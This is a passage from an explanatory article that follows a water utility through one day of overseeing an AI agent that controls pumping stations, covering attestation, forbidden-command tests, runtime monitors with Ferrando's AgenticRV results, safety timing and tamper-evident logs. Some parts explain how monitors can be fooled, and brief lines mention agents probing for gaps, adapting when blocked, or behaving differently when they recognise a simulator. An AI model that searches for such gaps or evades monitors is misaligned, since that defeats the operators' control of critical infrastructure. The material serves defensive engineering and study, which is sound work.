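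Checking the agent's account doesn't show what the agent could do with someone else's account. The agent at PocketOS, for example, used a token it had found on a computer. So the utility's program also searches the agent's server for passwords and tokens that shouldn't be there, although it can detect only the kinds its developers anticipated.

### 06:00: attesting the gateway's software

Correct permissions do little good if someone has replaced the software that applies them. When the gateway restarts at 06:00 after an update, it must prove by attestation which software it has loaded. Attestation relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all.

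A security chip in the gateway stores a value r. Before each piece of software c starts, the chip updates that value:

r(new) = H(r(old) ‖ H(c))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means the chip joins the two values. The final r depends on all the software and configuration the gateway measured and on the order in which they loaded. A server in the control room then sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs r and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares r with the value it expects. An attacker can't replay an old answer because it would contain the wrong random number.

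This morning the values don't match, so the server keeps the gateway disconnected and the station stays on its fixed levels. After 40 minutes an engineer finds that the manufacturer's update was genuine but nobody had added it to the list of approved software. Because of the delay, the utility misses out on some cheap electricity. If this happened with every update, staff would probably start approving mismatches without investigating them, so the utility needs to update the list before it installs the software.

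Attestation shows which software the gateway loaded, but that software may have a serious flaw. It also doesn't detect an attacker who changes the software in memory after it has started. The utility can also attest the agent's server to confirm that it loaded the model that engineers tested, but that model may still respond badly to a new situation. If a vendor runs the model in its own data centre, the utility can attest the server only with the vendor's support. Many old controllers have no security chip. Engineers can read the program out of such a controller and compare it with a trusted copy, but a compromised controller could return a clean copy while running something else.

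### 06:40: sending 300 forbidden commands

The utility runs its negative tests before the agent reconnects, as any operator should after changing a boundary. A test program logs in with the agent's account, from the agent's network location, and sends 300 commands that the gateway should refuse, picked at random from a large set of forbidden combinations of data points and values.

The tests must not cause harm if the boundary fails, so for most points the program writes the value that is already there. The chlorine dose, for example, would stay the same even if the command got through. Because an unchanged dose doesn't show that the command was blocked, the program counts a test as passed only if the gateway has recorded the refusal. The program also sends a permitted command first and confirms that it works, because a disconnected cable would stop all 300 commands too.

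The gateway refuses every command. By the 3/n rule used earlier for trips, the utility can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of commands like these would get through. This result covers only the gateway, because the controller never received the commands. Engineers have to test the controller's permissions separately, using a connection behind the gateway.

Random tests are also a poor way to find a single gap. If exactly one of the 398 points that the agent may not change accepted its commands, a program that picked a point at random 300 times would miss it about 47% of the time. Testing all 398 once would certainly find it and take only slightly longer. The utility should test every point each morning and use random tests for values and formats, which are too numerous to test in full. It should also test the edges of each limit. For example, the gateway should accept a target level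 of 3.50 metres and refuse 3.51, −3, and 350, which an agent might send if it switched to centimetres.

The 1% figure doesn't measure the risk from an agent that searches for gaps. If 1% of commands got through, an agent that tried 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that got through. A capable agent would search more cleverly. Townsend reports that the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory test adapted when something blocked them.

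The utility can at least make searching difficult by having the gateway suspend the agent after refusing five commands in an hour. Engineers turn this rule off for the morning's tests, then turn it back on and send five more forbidden commands to confirm that it works.

### 10:15: an approval for a different station

The gateway can judge most commands one at a time, but some rules depend on what happened earlier. Each station has a third pump for periods of high demand, and running it can burst an old pipe if the pressure is already high. The agent may therefore start the third pump at station s only under this rule:

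start(s) ⇒ approved(s) in the last 30 minutes ∧ pressure reading(s) in the last minute

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the sequence of events against a formal rule, such as one that lets the agent start a third pump at a station only after an operator has approved it for that station. For example, an operator approves the third pump at Hill station at 10:10, and at 10:15 the agent sends a command to start the third pump at River station. The monitor finds no approval for River, and the gateway blocks the command.

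The monitor can do this only because it receives the station's name with each event. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a precise condition for when a monitor has enough information. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of events, obs the part of a history that the monitor receives, and b the correct answer under the rule. The monitor can always answer correctly only if:

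obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor can work correctly only if histories that give it the same data also require the same decision. Suppose an engineer removed station names from the monitor's data to save space. "Approved at Hill, started at Hill" and "approved at Hill, started at River" would both become "approved, started". However good its software, the monitor would then have to allow both starts or block both, even though the first is permitted and the second is forbidden.

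Ferrando built a system called AgenticRV that connects different kinds of monitor to AI agents, and tested it on an invented agent that resolves computer incidents and reports on them. One monitor checked the sequence of events, including whether an approval and a backup point were recent enough. The other checked where each report was going and whether it contained a secret. Another test used both monitors but changed the information available to the sequence monitor.

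| Test | Monitors and their view | Unsafe actions carried out | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and reports | No monitor | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Repairs and reports | Sequence monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Repairs and reports | Report monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Repairs and reports | Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Reports on several incidents | Both, full view | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
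| Reports on several incidents | Both, but without incident names | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Reports on several incidents | Both, but without approvals | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

When the monitor's data didn't show which incident an approval belonged to, an approval for one incident let through a report on another. When the data didn't include approvals at all, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports. The pump monitor would fail in the same two ways with too little data.

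The experiments show that the design works as intended on cases Ferrando wrote. They don't show how often it would stop a real agent, because scripts chose every action. A separate demonstration used a small language model, but ran each scenario, four in all, only once. The monitors' speed is unlikely to be a problem. A guarded action took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitor and 1.2 with eight, although these monitors did no real analysis.

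#### Attempts and effects

At 10:15 the agent tried to start a pump, but the pump didn't start. Ferrando argues that a monitor has to distinguish attempts from effects. Suppose the utility's rule were "the agent never requests an unapproved start". The agent would have broken that rule at 10:15, and nothing could undo the request. A monitor that blocks commands once its rule has been broken would refuse every command for the rest of the day, including a start at River that an operator approved at 10:30.

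Shutting the agent out like this may be the right response to a serious attempt, but the later commands aren't necessarily dangerous. The pump monitor instead checks whether the current command would break the rule if the gateway let it through. It refuses the start at 10:15 and allows the one at 10:30. The monitor shouldn't be reset after each refusal, because a reset could erase the record that an operator had withdrawn an approval. The utility also logs every attempt, because an agent that often requests forbidden starts needs investigating even if none of them succeeds.

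Ferrando proves that a monitor of this kind can prevent every forbidden effect under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the system can hold it back.
2. The system handles checks and effects one at a time, so each check uses an up-to-date history.
3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, reliably blocks the action.

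The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a station may run at most two pumps, one is already running, and the agent sends two start commands at once. If the gateway checks them in parallel, each check finds only one pump running, so both commands pass and the station ends up with three. The gateway has to finish handling the first command before it checks the second. Ferrando's experiments did not include simultaneous commands.

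Ferrando's sequence monitor measured how recent an approval was by counting events. If an approval is valid for six events and seven have passed, it has expired. But if someone filters out two routine events, the monitor counts five and accepts the expired approval. The pump rule measures recency in minutes, which avoids this problem but makes the monitor depend on a correct clock.

#### Rules that no monitor can decide

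A monitor cannot check some rules even if it observes the whole system. Under Schneider's conditions, the rule "the reservoir will eventually refill" needs a deadline, such as 06:00, before a monitor can check it.

Adding a deadline doesn't make it possible to verify the rule "the agent would behave the same way if nobody were monitoring it", because engineers would have to compare what the agent did with what it would have done unmonitored. They can look for differences in a simulator, but the agent may recognise the simulator, and a good result would still be only indirect evidence about the live station.

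### 14:05: ninety seconds to an overflow

At 14:05 the valve on the outlet of the main station's tank jams shut while the pumps are filling the tank at 300 litres per second. The tank has room for another 27,000 litres, so it will overflow in 90 seconds and flood the room containing the pumps' electrical equipment. The agent has stayed within its limits all day, and its schedule was reasonable until the valve jammed.

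The 90 seconds are the process safety time, which IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, counts from the moment of the failure. The utility has to fit three steps into that time:

| Step | Operator decides | Automatic block |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the rising water | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Decide to stop the flow | 60 seconds | 1 second |
| Close the inlet valve | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
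| **Total** | **105 seconds** | **46 seconds** |
| Compared with 90 seconds | 15 seconds too late | 44 seconds to spare |

If the station relied on its operator, the tank would overflow before the valve closed, and up to 4,500 litres would spill. The operator would have to decide within 45 seconds, which is possible for someone watching the right screen but unlikely for someone on the telephone. Requiring human approval for every emergency closure would make this station more dangerous. A conventional circuit instead closes the valve and stops the pumps, which would otherwise push against the closed valve. The reservoirs hold enough water to supply the town while a crew repairs the outlet.

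The utility calculated the 90 seconds for a tank filled to 3.5 metres, the highest target the agent may set. This follows *Process Safety Time*, a short definition from the engineering users' association EEMUA, which advises that a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. If managers raised the agent's limit and left room for only 18,000 litres, the tank would overflow in 60 seconds. Changing the agent's permissions can therefore use up the safety system's margin even if the safety system itself stays the same.

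#### How much margin is enough

Engineers disagree about how to count the available time. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the IEC 61511 committee, considers the process safety time misleading because it begins before the equipment can detect anything. In January 2025 he said the committee planned to base the requirement on a "maximum equipment response time", which begins when the reading reaches the level that triggers the safety function. At the tank, the water takes 20 seconds to reach that level, which leaves 70 seconds for the equipment to respond, and it takes 26.

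A common rule of thumb requires the equipment to respond within half the available time. The tank passes easily by Marszal's count, since 26 is less than half of 70. It narrowly fails if the count starts at the fault, because 46 is slightly more than half of 90. Marszal rejects the rule and requires only that the whole function be faster than the limit.

In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for safety engineers, Dearden (2022) also calls the rule somewhat arbitrary but gives a good reason to keep some margin. Valves stick and sensors foul, so a safety function may get slower every year. Allowing it half the available time amounts to assuming it will slow by about 7% a year, compounded, over ten years. At that rate, the tank's valve would take 50 seconds after ten years, and the total would be 71 seconds. At 10% a year, the valve would take 68 seconds and the total would be 89,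 one second under the limit.

Measuring the valve makes more sense than arguing about the percentage. The utility times a full closure every three months and would repair the valve long before closure took 68 seconds. A new valve that closed in five seconds would give more margin, but stopping a large flow that quickly could send a damaging pressure surge down the pipe.

### 16:00: a drill without the agent

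The utility also has to know that it can operate without the agent. At 16:00 an engineer disconnects it, and the controllers run all six stations on fixed levels for the rest of the shift. At River station, the staff switch off the controller as well, read the water level from a gauge, and start the pumps by hand.

*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on the 2026 SANS industrial security survey, which had 696 respondents. Only 15% thought their organisation could fully keep its critical processes running safely by hand, without central control systems, beyond 48 hours. Another 34% thought they could partly do so, and 40% didn't know. The OT Cyber Coalition cited the 15% figure in its November report on AI security, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026).

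Zorz describes the survey respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, describes them as IT and security professionals. If Muncaster is right, some of the 40% may not know what the plant's operators can do. The survey question also concerned the loss of central control, which is much worse than losing an AI agent because a utility that loses only its agent still has its conventional automation.

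Managers were far more optimistic. In a smaller sample of security chiefs, all expected their plants to keep running if the company's office IT were completely compromised, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Yet the plant managers, engineers and operators who would run those controls are required to attend only 58% of the exercises, compared with 83% for the office IT security team.

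Having a plan is also much easier than having the capacity to carry it out. In the 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations reported having a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that 32% of organisations tested their industrial recovery plans annually and 16% never formally tested them. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they don't show a decline.

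The drill at River goes well, but it lasts only three hours. Running all six stations by hand around the clock would take twelve people, with one at each station on each of two alternating 12-hour shifts. The utility has only nine qualified people, so staffing every station for the first shift would leave three rested people for the second. A three-hour drill would not reveal this shortage, so the utility should also draw up a full 48-hour rota and phone the people on it to see who could come.

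AI could make the staff shortage worse. Muncaster reports that a third of organisations are deploying AI or automation to make up for a lack of staff, and 68% said losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their response to an incident. If the utility fills its next vacancy with a second agent, it will have eight qualified people. The SANS survey recommends testing at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

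Water utilities may need those operators for reasons unrelated to their own AI. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a cyberattack in late July 2026 targeted the operational technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports similar attacks in at least a dozen states.

### 23:55: one command too many

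The gateway and the controller keep separate logs, and a program compares them just before midnight. The gateway forwarded 212 commands from the agent's account, but the controller received 213. The extra command arrived at 18:50, when a technician ending the drill plugged a laptop directly into the controller and used the agent's login to restore the pump schedule.

The command was harmless, but it exposed a route around the gateway. The morning's checks missed this route because they tested the gateway and the permissions on the controller, which allow the agent's account to change the schedule. The utility gives the technician a separate account and sets the controller to accept the agent's account only from the gateway's address.

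The comparison is useful only if nobody has altered the logs. To make changes visible, each device links its entries with the same kind of hash function that the security chip uses. If e(n) is the nth entry, its fingerprint is:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ e(n))

Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries, so deleting the 18:50 command changes every later fingerprint. An intruder with full control of the device could recalculate them all, so every ten minutes the device sends its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor, who keeps it on a computer the utility can't change. The intruder could then alter only the entries made since the last fingerprint was sent without being noticed.

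Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning it reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. The auditor's fingerprints could prove that someone had deleted a day's entries but couldn't restore them, so the utility also needs a copy elsewhere. Protecting the log also doesn't correct false entries, such as a reading of 2.8 metres from a faulty sensor when the tank is full.

### The evidence file for an outside auditor

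An auditor who visits once a year can't watch the station every day, and a certificate stating that all checks passed would be little better than a policy statement. The file should contain enough of the original evidence for the auditor to repeat some of the work:

| Evidence in the file | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The agent's limits and the calculations behind them | Recalculate the 90 seconds for the highest level the agent may set |
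| The approved permissions, each daily comparison and every change | Read the live permissions from the controller and compare them |
| Attestation results and the list of approved software | Check the signatures and look for updates that staff approved after a mismatch |
| The negative tests, the refusals and the test program | Repeat some tests, add new ones and try to reach the controller by another route |
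| The monitors' rules and the events each monitor receives | Look for two histories that appear the same but need different answers |
| Records of watchdog tests and valve timings | Unplug the agent and time a valve closure |
| Drill reports and the 48-hour rota | Ask the operators on the rota whether they know they are on it |
| The gateway's and controller's logs | Recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the auditor's own copies |
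| Failures, exceptions and the names of those who accepted them | Check that known problems appear and that somebody has fixed them |

The last item may be the most informative. In one day this utility found a wrong permission, an unlisted update and a route around its gateway. If a real utility's file recorded no failures in a year, the auditor should suspect the checks. The auditor could test them by having an engineer give the agent's account one extra, harmless permission without telling the people who run the daily comparison, then seeing whether they report it the next morning.
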